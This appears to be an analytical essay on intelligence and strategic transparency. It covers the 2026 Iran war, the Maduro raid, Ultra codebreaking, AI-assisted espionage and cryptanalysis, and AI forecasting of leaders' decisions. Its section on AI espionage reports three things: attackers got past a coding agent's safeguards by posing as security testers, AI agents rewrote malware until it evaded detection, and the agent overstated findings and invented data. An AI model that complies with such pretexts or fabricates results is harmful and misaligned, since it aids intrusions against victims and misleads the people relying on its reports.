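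American officials have low confidence in the November figure because they find it hard to track how many missiles are in storage or ready to fire, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). Satellites can't photograph missiles in tunnels. The pre-war total was also an estimate, so any error in it remains after the losses are subtracted. Strikes on decoys can also inflate the count of losses. According to FPRI, two F-14 fighters that Israel hit at a Tehran airport in June 2025 were out of service or dummies. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said such assessments could be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

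The Pentagon preferred to count launches, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said on 19 March that Iranian ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% since the war began. If about half the launchers were intact two weeks later, many must have been trapped, in hiding or held back. Keeping launchers underground is a military gain because crews in tunnels are not firing, but the gain lasts only as long as the attacker keeps aircraft overhead and has bombs in stock.

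These survival rates do not carry over directly to Russian or Chinese nuclear launchers. The attackers used conventional weapons, which only blocked the entrances of many bases that nuclear weapons could have destroyed. A nuclear attacker would also hope to finish in less than an hour, before crews could disperse or dig anything out. Even so, American forces alone had struck more than 12,300 targets by 1 April, with command of the air, and the attackers still could not agree on how many launchers were left. Commanders that unsure of the number of surviving launchers could not have assured their president that a nuclear rival was disarmed.

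### What the knowledge bought

The strikes did serious damage. By early April the United States said it had damaged or destroyed more than 155 Iranian vessels, and the White House said the same of two-thirds of Iran's missile and drone production sites. But intelligence can identify targets faster than factories can replace the missiles used against them. American forces fired about 1,100 stealthy long-range cruise missiles, more than 1,000 Tomahawks (roughly ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year) and more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors.

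Israel had hoped to end the threat from Iran's missiles and allied militias, block its path to a nuclear weapon, and weaken the regime until Iranians could overthrow it. The Philadelphia Inquirer judged at the end of March that these goals seemed elusive. More militant subordinates had often replaced the officials who were killed, and no street protests had followed. Senior Israeli officials described the regime as battered but stable. The Islamic Republic kept its institutions and security forces and continued to fight, though President Trump argued that regime change had already happened because the new leaders were "all very different" from the old ones.

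Iran's strongest reply was to attack shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's daily oil consumption, and the attacks stopped most of the traffic. Iran did not need to match its enemies' intelligence to do this, because tankers are huge, slow and confined to a narrow channel. It could threaten them with mines, small boats and missiles fired from the coast. The air campaign had concentrated on weapons that could reach American allies, and in early April many of the coastal missiles were still intact. The Revolutionary Guards' navy, which carries out most of the harassment of ships, had kept about half its strength.

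A ceasefire began on 8 April, and the United States blockaded Iran's ports five days later, after talks failed. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, and both lifted their blockades. The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on merchant ships. Trump then reimposed the US blockade. ABC News' *Trump's Strait of Hormuz blockade erases the last concession to Iran* (2026) reported that this undid what was left of the deal. In September the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, began an offensive that spread the fighting.

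The United States and Iran reached no settlement in the autumn. The United States struck Iran again in early November while talks continued, according to Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026). The Republicans lost Congress that month, and many observers partly blamed the war and its effect on fuel prices. On 1 December Trump said he no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had "clear, specific" plans to break the blockade. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported Iranian claims that more tankers had hit mines in the strait despite American protection. On 5 December PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) described a war that "still has no end in sight".

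One-sided transparency therefore gave the attackers great freedom to destroy targets in Iran, but nine months later it had not made Iran accept their terms. This was partly because they never tried to occupy the country, and a government that keeps its police and soldiers can survive a great deal of bombing. With the same intelligence, a larger stock of bunker-busters might have produced a better military result. It is less clear that any amount of knowledge about individual leaders would have brought the government down.

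### Missed warnings or ignored ones

Analysts disagree about whether American and Israeli intelligence agencies failed to foresee Iran's response or political leaders ignored what the agencies told them. Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* argues that the agencies' skill at finding people may have hidden a serious gap in collection. Washington and Jerusalem seemed unprepared when Iran attacked more than a dozen countries in the region and closed the strait. The article lists basic questions the agencies may not have answered, such as who was making the important decisions in Tehran, how healthy the new supreme leader was and whether Iran would keep hitting energy sites in the Gulf. A source who can report where a leader sleeps may not be able to answer such questions.

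RUSI puts more of the blame on the White House. Weeks before the war, the CIA reportedly judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei if he died. Its director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical". American planners had spent decades preparing for a closure of the strait. In RUSI's view, an administration that took these warnings seriously would have moved more air defences to the Gulf states beforehand and prioritised the Guards' small boats over the regular navy's ships.

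Both accounts may be partly right, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. The agencies could warn that Iran might close the strait without having a source who could tell them that it had decided to, or on which day it would. Just Security acknowledges that decision-makers may not have listened. RUSI's account relies heavily on leaks, and officials whose warnings were ignored have a motive to leak them. But the attackers' deployments are independent evidence that Washington did not expect the response it got, whatever its analysts had written.

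The expected uprising is a clearer case of bad forecasting. Mossad reportedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that covert action could set off a quick and successful revolt, and he passed this on to Trump. Whether Iranians would revolt was a mystery, rather than a secret like Khamenei's movements, so no hacked database could have settled it. It depended on what millions of people would do under bombing and in fear of their own police, and most of them had probably not decided.

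The dispute matters for premise 5 because more spies or better models might fill a gap in collection, but they would not help a president who has accurate warnings and prefers his own instinct. This problem recurs in the history of surprise attacks.

### The capture of Maduro

The United States had carried out a smaller operation of the same kind on 3 January 2026, when its forces seized Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in Caracas. American agencies had spent months studying where he lived and travelled, what he ate and wore, and what pets he had, according to Defense One's *US spy agencies contributed to operation that captured Maduro* (2026). The National Security Agency helped locate targets and listened for signs that Venezuela was moving troops or switching on its radars.

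Maduro had boasted in September that the Americans could not hack the phone China had given him. The phone may have made little difference, since the CIA reportedly had a spy in his inner circle and a team on the ground that had followed him since August (Just Security, *U.S. Intelligence in a Post-Maduro Venezuela*, 2026). The raid took more than 150 aircraft and months of rehearsal. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the US military had used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the operation. Nobody has disclosed what Claude did, so the raid is weak evidence about what AI adds to such a hunt.

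The operation worked quickly because it only had to find one man at one time, not count or destroy an arsenal. It did not decide who would govern Venezuela. The CIA had concluded in a classified report that members of Maduro's own circle were best placed to lead the next government, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over as acting president. She could still order the arrest of the general responsible for presidential security, which suggests that the state had not collapsed when Maduro was removed.

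The raid's success may have made the war with Iran look easier than it was. RUSI thinks the relatively bloodless capture inflated Trump's expectations of what could happen in Tehran, which he attacked eight weeks later.

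## Reading a rival's secrets through codebreaking and cyber espionage

A satellite can detect an invasion force once the troops start to gather, but someone who reads the rival's messages may learn the invasion's date, route and purpose while the troops are still in barracks. Codebreaking turns intercepted messages back into readable text. Cyber espionage can track people, as Israel did with Tehran's hacked traffic cameras, but a hacker inside a general staff's network could also read its files. Both methods bear on premise 2, that the leader can collect the traces, because they could reveal plans and weaknesses that cameras and radar mostly miss. They also bear on premise 4, because a rival that suspects a leak can change its ciphers or repair its networks.

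### Ultra and the Atlantic convoys

Ultra was the Allied code name for intelligence from the enemy's more important ciphers in the Second World War. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England produced most of it, largely from messages that German operators had encrypted on a machine called Enigma. The machine replaced each letter with another according to settings that the operators changed regularly. Different parts of the German forces used different sets of settings, called keys, so breaking the air force's keys did not let the codebreakers read the navy's messages.

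*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) describes how Britain used German naval Enigma messages after Bletchley broke the cipher in June 1941. Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. U-boats, the German submarines that hunted merchant ships, received their orders by radio, so the British could learn where the submarines were waiting and send convoys another way.

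| Period | Could Bletchley read the U-boats' messages? | Allied shipping losses |
|---|---|---|
| March to June 1941 | Only from June | 282,000 tons a month |
| July to December 1941 | Yes, with little delay | 120,000 tons a month |
| Autumn 1942 | No, Germany had a new key | A huge increase on the convoy routes |
| December 1942 to February 1943 | Yes | Much lower, although more U-boats were at sea |
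| March 1943 | Often | Close to a level that could have disrupted Britain's supplies |
| April and May 1943 | Often | Sinkings in convoys fell by two-thirds, and Germany withdrew its U-boats |

Until March 1943, shipping losses fell when Bletchley could read the messages and rose when it could not, which is good evidence that the decrypts mattered. Losses may also have fallen in late 1941 partly because Germany moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, to the Mediterranean, though it did so because Ultra was helping the British sink Axis supply ships there. Hinsley cites a calculation that Ultra saved about 350 merchant ships in the second half of 1941.

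By March 1943 there were too many U-boats for convoys to avoid. The historian John Keegan (2007) notes that U-boats still inflicted heavy losses on some convoys that winter and spring, although the British were frequently reading Enigma in real time. The Allies won after they gained stronger escorts, better radar and enough aircraft to cover the middle of the ocean. Ultra, the intelligence from decrypted messages, then helped them find submarines that they now had the means to sink. According to the British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, Hinsley called Ultra a "war-shortener" rather than a "war winner". He thought the war would have lasted at least a year longer without it, and perhaps two.

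### Why Crete fell

In May 1941 Germany attacked Crete from the air. Bletchley had decrypted full details of the plan in good time. The defenders, under Major-General Bernard Freyberg, had about 42,000 troops against 22,000, but they lost the island in 13 days.

Freyberg knew the German plan, but Germany had about 600 bombers and fighters for the battle, and the British had withdrawn their last fighters from the island. Many of his troops had just escaped from mainland Greece without their heavy weapons. The German paratroopers still needed an airfield so that transport aircraft could bring reinforcements. On the first night, the New Zealand officer holding the hill above Maleme airfield lost contact with his forward companies, believed the enemy had overrun them, and withdrew. German mountain troops began landing there the next day.

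Freyberg had also kept many troops facing the sea. His son later blamed the rules protecting Ultra, which supposedly barred Freyberg from moving men to Maleme on the basis of decrypts alone. Other historians think he misread a decrypt and expected the main threat to come by sea. The advance warning still had some value. Germany lost 284 aircraft and nearly 6,000 men killed, wounded or missing, and it never again attempted an airborne assault on that scale. Hinsley credits Ultra with turning the German success into a "Pyrrhic victory".

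### Protecting a source by not using it

If the Germans had realised that the Allies were reading Enigma, they could have changed their machines or procedures. The British therefore attributed many decrypts to an imaginary spy called Boniface. Liaison officers handed commanders a summary, waited while they read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Before attacking a supply ship that decrypts had located, the British often sent an aircraft over it, so that the crew would think the aircraft had found them.

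The choice between using and saving a source can be put as a simple rule. Acting on a secret is worthwhile only if

b > p × V

where b is the benefit of acting, p the added chance of exposing the source, and V what the source would be worth in future. Suppose decrypts save 30 ships a month and the navy expects to keep reading them for a year, so V is 360 ships. An operation that would save ten more ships, but has a 5% chance of making the enemy change its cipher, costs 18 ships on average and isn't worth it. A cover story that cuts the risk to 1% lowers the cost to 3.6 ships, and the navy should go ahead.

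The rule affects premise 5, that the leader can use what it knows to disarm or coerce its rival. A state planning one disarming strike can use all its sources on the same day, since it has little reason to save them for afterwards, while a state that wants to coerce a rival over many months has to ration what it reveals. Even the state planning a strike may have to let smaller attacks succeed before that day to keep its access secret.

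Sources can also disappear without anyone exposing them. Bletchley lost the ability to read the German army's Enigma in North Africa in December 1941. It recovered one key, but not until the following April. That spring, Ultra gave a month's notice that General Erwin Rommel would attack in the desert, but no information about how. Similarly, American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic cipher before Pearl Harbor but did not find the plan of attack. During the first half of the desert battle, decryption took at least a week. From January to June 1942, the Germans were also reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which gave Rommel a source of his own.

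### What AI changes in espionage

Stealing secrets from a computer network used to require many skilled people to find a flaw in the software, move through the network without alerting its owners, and analyze the stolen data. AI can now do much of this work.

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and at first restricted the strongest functions to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A government that works closely with such companies may therefore have better tools than rivals limited to the public versions.

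The first well-documented spying campaign run mostly by AI used a publicly available product. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group that the company identified as Chinese and state-sponsored used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, gives a slightly more cautious attribution, a "likely China nexus".

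Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They got past the model's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. The AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, often against several targets at once, and made several requests a second at its busiest. In one example, the AI took one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. If each intrusion needed two hours of machine time and ten minutes of human attention, one person could supervise twelve at once.

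Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. In at least one, the agent searched a technology company's databases and sorted the stolen material by intelligence value. But it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and "discoveries" that were already public. Operators can quickly test a password, but an invented detail in a summary of a war plan would be much harder to check.

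Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which an espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) adds that Western agencies link the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software recognised one of its programs, AI agents rebuilt the program until the software no longer detected it, so the group could get past each new defence with little effort.

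The group mainly targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. From that one theft it recovered the system's design, component list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. Ukraine's enemy thus learned about future weapons and their supply chain, which a camera over the front could not have shown.

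Criminals have similar tools. In another 2026 case, thieves broke into one software provider and used it to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic concluded from its cases that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers held over lone criminals, CyberScoop reported. If so, AI improves hacking for others besides the state that leads in AI. Anthropic found no hacking that used its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, so a leading state could probably do more than these campaigns show. But as Martin notes, the company did not say how much misuse it detects overall, and a few notable cases can't show how often such attacks succeed.

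Both groups also exposed themselves by using a rival country's AI. Because they had used Anthropic's model, the company could reconstruct their methods and many of their targets, and it passed intelligence to the authorities. A state that lags in AI and spies with the leader's model makes itself more transparent to the leader. It can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, but that model may be weaker.

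### The cryptography findings of 2026

Good encryption protects messages even when a spy can copy them, so a mathematical weakness in it could expose far more than a break-in at one badly defended network. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

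Later findings concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December the NSA told operators of American national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. The two companies withheld their methods and said they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

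Nobody has said publicly which systems are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and advised organisations to assume that the problem covers RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Computers use these methods to agree on a secret key over an open line, and anyone who recovers the key can read the messages that follow.

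The weaknesses do not yet let anyone read everything. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that American agencies said the weaknesses posed no "immediate and widespread threat". *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. American officials also feared that China might steal the work.

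The NSA asked the companies to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their work. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The agency was also considering whether to require security clearances for researchers and to see any significant results first. The joint statement mentions tighter safeguards but no pause.

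One of the sources complained that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working at full speed, a two-month pause would use up most of that lead. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the US could not "maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA may be continuing the research itself, but that would not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the same weakness.

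The government's warning also reduced any advantage the US might have gained in secret. American banks use many of the same encryption methods as foreign ministries, so a public warning to the banks also reaches the ministries. China's own public-key standard, SM2, relies on elliptic curves, and Chinese officials can read Prince's advice too. Washington could have kept quiet to preserve its access, but its own systems would then have stayed exposed to any rival that found the flaws.

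Switching to new encryption protects only future messages. The NSA warned that adversaries were already storing encrypted data to decrypt later, and American agencies presumably do the same. Suppose a ministry finishes switching its systems at the end of 2028, and its messages stay sensitive for ten years. Anyone who recorded messages sent before the switch and breaks the old encryption before the end of 2038 will still learn something useful. A launcher's position from 2026 would be useless by then, but a submarine's design or an informant's name might still matter.

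Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought in July that AI had become good at codebreaking at about the best possible time. Governments and companies were already replacing their old public-key methods, so they could test the new ones before relying on them. Green's optimism depends on AI not breaking the new methods as well.

### Why a leader could not read everything

A state may keep its most sensitive plans off any network that an outsider can reach. Until the end of 1943, German forces in western Europe communicated by land-line, so Ultra could not show whether they would be too strong for an Allied invasion. The Allies relied instead on agents, resistance groups, captured documents and photographs. In early 1944 more of the traffic moved to radio, and Bletchley broke several of the new ciphers. By the time of the landings, the Allied list of 58 German divisions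 was right in all but two details that affected the fighting. One was the exact location of a tank division near Caen, which was decisive in the Allies' failure to take the city in the first two days.

A modern government can also keep a plan on paper, or on computers with no outside connection. This works well for a dozen planners but is harder once thousands of soldiers need orders, and a state that avoids networks will coordinate its forces more slowly. A spy may therefore get access to the plan only once it is under way, when reading it has much less advantage over watching the troops.

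A rival can also plant false files. If it leaves ten invented war plans beside the real one, a thief with no other evidence has a one-in-eleven chance of picking the right one. Language models make such documents easy to write, and a rival that knows how the thief's software ranks files could make the false ones look especially valuable. The thief can compare each plan with other evidence, such as fuel orders and training schedules. A steady stream of messages is harder to fake than one folder. By July 1942, Bletchley was reading 4,000 decrypts a month about Axis shipping in the Mediterranean, and ships kept appearing where the decrypts indicated they would.

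### When intrusion outruns repair

Defenders can use AI to find and repair the same flaws. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that their letter also said AI was already helping defenders "fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years".

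The time for which a flaw stays useful to the leader is roughly

lead in finding it + time the rival needs to repair it

If the leader finds a flaw 90 days before its rival, and the rival then needs six months to update its systems, the leader has about nine months of access. Better AI helps the rival find the flaw sooner, but it may do much less to speed up the updates, because soldiers still have to take old radars and command posts out of service to install them. The leader therefore gains most against a state with old or custom-built equipment and few engineers. If both sides have similar models, a defender that searches its own code first will tend to find the flaws that the attacker would have used.

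The attacker also needs only one working flaw to enter a network, so partial repair gives little protection against a well-prepared intruder. Suppose the leader knows 20 flaws in a rival's network, and the rival has independently repaired 90% of all its flaws. The chance that the rival has closed all 20 is only about 12%, rising to 82% if it has repaired 99%.

Reading every network at once is much harder than entering one. If the leader can read each of ten command networks 90% of the time, and interruptions are independent, it can read all ten at once only about 35% of the time. A rival that discovers one intrusion may also inspect or shut down the other nine networks, so the leader could lose several sources at the same time.

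An intelligence service that copied a rival's weapon designs or list of software flaws would keep them after the rival closed the breach, though the rival could still repair the flaws on the list. The theft might take only a night. In one of the criminal cases that Anthropic described, hackers copied a software company's data in bulk within hours of breaking in. To read a rival's current orders, however, the leading state would need continuing access. To support a disarming strike, that access would have to last through the crisis, when the rival is most likely to change its keys, disconnect its networks and send its missile units new orders.

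## Predicting what foreign leaders will decide

A spy who can read everything in a rival's network sees only the orders that someone has already written. In a crisis, the leading state would also want to know which orders the rival's president will give next. Those orders are often a mystery rather than a secret, because the president has not yet decided, and his decision may depend on what the leading state does in the meantime.

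Suppose analysts correctly predict that a neighbour will invade if the border stays thinly defended. Their government sends troops, the neighbour decides not to invade, and the forecast looks wrong. The government needed a separate forecast for each action it might take, but it can check only the forecast for the action it took. Premise 3, that AI can turn traces into correct and timely knowledge, is therefore much harder to meet for decisions than for objects, even without the limits that chaos and random choices impose.

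### Profiles and speeches

Intelligence agencies have long studied foreign leaders as individuals. CIA analysts combine spies' reports with public information to write profiles meant to predict a leader's behaviour, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. Political psychologists also analyse leaders' speeches. One method sorts verbs by who is acting and how friendly the action is. If a president describes other countries as doing 60 friendly things and 40 hostile ones, the score for how he sees the world is (60 − 40)/100, or 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. A steady fall in the score may mean that he now sees the world as more hostile.

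AI makes it easy to score every speech in every language. But aides write many of the speeches, leaders tailor them to an audience, and the scores describe a leader's attitude rather than what he will decide. Profiles of leaders are also hard to prove wrong, because a description like "cautious, but willing to gamble when cornered" fits both an invasion and a retreat.

Forecasts that state a probability are easier to check, and intelligence analysts have done fairly well on them. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) describes a study of two Canadian teams that covered the Middle East and Africa. In Policy Options, a researcher on a study of this kind wrote that its analysts far outperformed the experts tested by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but warned that the two studies were too different for a simple comparison. MITRE, a research organisation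 that works for the US government, found that forecasts in the intelligence reports it checked were "reasonably calibrated", and that events happened more often when the analysts' wording was more confident.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a computer model that treats a decision as the result of bargaining. Experts list everyone with a stake in an issue and estimate where each stands on a scale, how much influence they have, and how much they care. The model calculates which position would beat every alternative in a vote weighted by influence and level of concern. It then simulates rounds in which each participant decides whether to press others to change their positions, until the positions stop changing.

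*Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith of Australia's defence research agency, reproduces his data on ten European governments that disagreed about when to introduce car emission standards. Each government's weight is its influence multiplied by the priority it gave the issue. The governments that wanted four years have a total weight of 24.8, those that wanted seven have 9.3, and those that wanted ten have 33.6. Seven years beats ten by 34.1 to 33.6, because the governments that wanted four years would rather have seven than ten. If the experts had rated Britain's priority at 95 instead of 90, ten years would have won. A small error in an expert's estimate can therefore change the model's starting point by three years, which concerned Scholz and his co-authors.

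The CIA tested the model on real questions, such as what the Philippines would do about American military bases. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, told the Hoover Institution that the tests covered "scores of issues", with forecasts made before the events, and that the model was right 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita writes in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that, in Feder's study, the experts who supplied the data also got the general direction right 90% of the time. But the model was more precise. It predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts.

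Critics objected to the scoring. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green concluded from the two 90% figures that the model and the experts did equally well. Tetlock pointed out that a weather forecaster in Phoenix can be right 90% of the time by never predicting rain, and that someone who always predicts war will never miss one. If nine in ten policy disputes end with little change, a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will also be right 90% of the time. Tetlock added that it is easy to beat individual experts, since the average of several experts' forecasts usually beats them too.

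Bueno de Mesquita replied by comparing a newer version of his model with the assumption that nothing would change. Using data from 1980, the model forecast how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year to 2008. It did worse than assuming no change in the 1980s but better after about 1990. However, he published this version in 2009, when the outcomes were already known, so hindsight could have influenced its design. Competing models outperformed his older version in a 2006 test on European Union decisions, and *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) reports that the newer one outperformed its competitors in most tests.

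Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. Bueno de Mesquita has not published his code, which his former firm owns, or described how he gets the data from experts. Scholz and colleagues found errors in his published descriptions but reproduced his results fairly closely. The model is most plausible for disputes among many known participants over an issue whose possible outcomes fit on a scale. It would probably help much less in predicting a surprise attack planned by a few people whom the experts had not listed.

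### Statistical conflict warning

Forecasters can also look for patterns that tend to come before unrest or war, instead of studying individual leaders. The Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had a budget of $40 million for 2007 to 2011. According to Parus Analytics, software converted 8.5 million news stories into records of events. The system was meant to forecast political instability in Asia 6 to 24 months ahead with 70–80% accuracy.

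That target would still allow many false alarms. Suppose instability occurs in 5% of cases, and a system is right 80% of the time both when instability is coming and when it isn't. Only about 17% of its warnings would be correct. Such warnings may be good enough for deciding which countries deserve an analyst's attention, but a government would not move troops based on one.

### Chatbots that play presidents

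Language models can be used to simulate a particular person. By January 2025 the CIA had spent two years developing a tool that let analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The agency's chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, praised how quickly and cheaply it had built the tool. The Star's report on the tool gives no figures for how often the virtual leaders' answers matched what the real leaders did.

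Recent experiments show some of the difficulties, though they compare models with ordinary participants, not presidents. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) put language models and people through the same geopolitical simulations. The models often made similar choices to people at first, but nearly all of them diverged from people in later rounds as the situation grew more complicated. They also diverged from one another. Grok and Mistral's model changed course more sharply than people did between the first two rounds, while Qwen barely changed. An analyst's impression of a foreign president could therefore depend on which model played him. The models also rarely justified their actions in terms of rivalry or the balance of power, which is a serious fault in a simulated adversary.

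Presidents also listen to advisers. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups judged an adversary more resolved than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. A simulation of a government therefore has to specify whose views the president hears and who makes the final decision. In a closed regime, those details may be as well hidden as the decision.

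### AI forecasters against the best people

AI has made much clearer progress at forecasting events without imitating the people involved. The usual human benchmark is superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

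The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. "Market" questions come from prediction websites and often concern one-off events. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions with a Brier score of about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). The institute had estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that AI would match superforecasters overall around November.

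It happened sooner. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models.

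The human sample in that comparison is old and fairly small. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Newer AI systems answer different questions, and the institute adjusts for this statistically. According to *The copier line*, the human score is based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. The two groups have equal weight, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that improving machines are competing with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

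Live tournaments avoid this problem. The forecasting website Metaculus asks a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best bots the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The scores below are the bots' average points per question relative to the professionals, so a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) gives the whole series.

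| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The bots did slightly worse than people on the 63 yes-or-no questions and better on the 21 that asked for a number, though Metaculus warns that these groups are too small to prove much. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

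Another contest, the Metaculus Cup, has about fifty questions a season, which have included whether the United States would attack Iran. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August, AI systems held first place and half of the top ten places in the summer Cup. He works with the company whose AI came third in the spring, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

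AI that matches the best forecasters can give any foreign ministry many good forecasts at little expense. The leading state gains an advantage only if its rival can't get similar forecasts, and several of the top systems come from small companies that use commercially available models. Secret information might give the leading state more of an edge, because an intelligence agency could add intercepts and reports from human sources to the public information that the tournament bots rely on.

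### Common questions and rare choices

Many forecasting questions have a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. For example, forecasters can use years of monthly counts to estimate whether a country will see more than 50 violent incidents next month. But a president's decision about whether to order an invasion this year may have no close precedent. American planners had long known that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz, but they had no series of past wars from which to calculate how likely it was.

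Forecasts of a rare event can have a good average score and still be useless. If one of 100 tense borders will see an invasion, someone who gives every border a 1% chance gets an average Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent, but hasn't identified which country is in danger.

Rare events also make it hard to learn whose forecasts to trust. If one analyst puts the chance of invasion at 10% and another at 20%, an invasion is unlikely under both forecasts. Telling with reasonable confidence which analyst was right would take roughly 70 comparable crises, more than any president faces.

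### What to do about a 20% chance of invasion

Even with a correct probability, a government may not know what to do. Suppose a neighbour has a 20% chance of invading in the next three months if nothing changes. An invasion would cost the government $100 billion if it had not prepared and $70 billion if it had mobilised. Mobilising would cost $2 billion, and attacking first would cost $60 billion for certain.

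| What the government does | Chance of invasion | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $20 billion |
| Mobilises, and the neighbour ignores it | 20% | $16 billion |
| Mobilises, and this deters the neighbour | 10% | $9 billion |
| Mobilises, and this alarms the neighbour | 35% | $26.5 billion |
| Attacks first | – | $60 billion |

The estimated 20% chance of invasion is low enough to rule out attacking first, which would start a war that had an 80% chance of never happening. The estimate is not enough to decide whether to mobilise. Mobilising is better unless it raises the chance of invasion above about 26%, which depends on how the neighbour's president would interpret it. Refining the first estimate from 20% to 21% would not help predict that interpretation.

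The government still does better with a numerical probability than with a phrase such as "a real possibility". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, a study of 888,328 geopolitical forecasts by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, found that replacing the numbers with the broad categories that such phrases express made the forecasts less accurate. But the calculation also needs a value for each outcome. According to an article published by the CIA, an attempt in the 1970s to bring this kind of decision analysis to Israel's government required decision makers to state their values explicitly. Politicians may not want to do this when it means writing down how many lives a piece of territory is worth.

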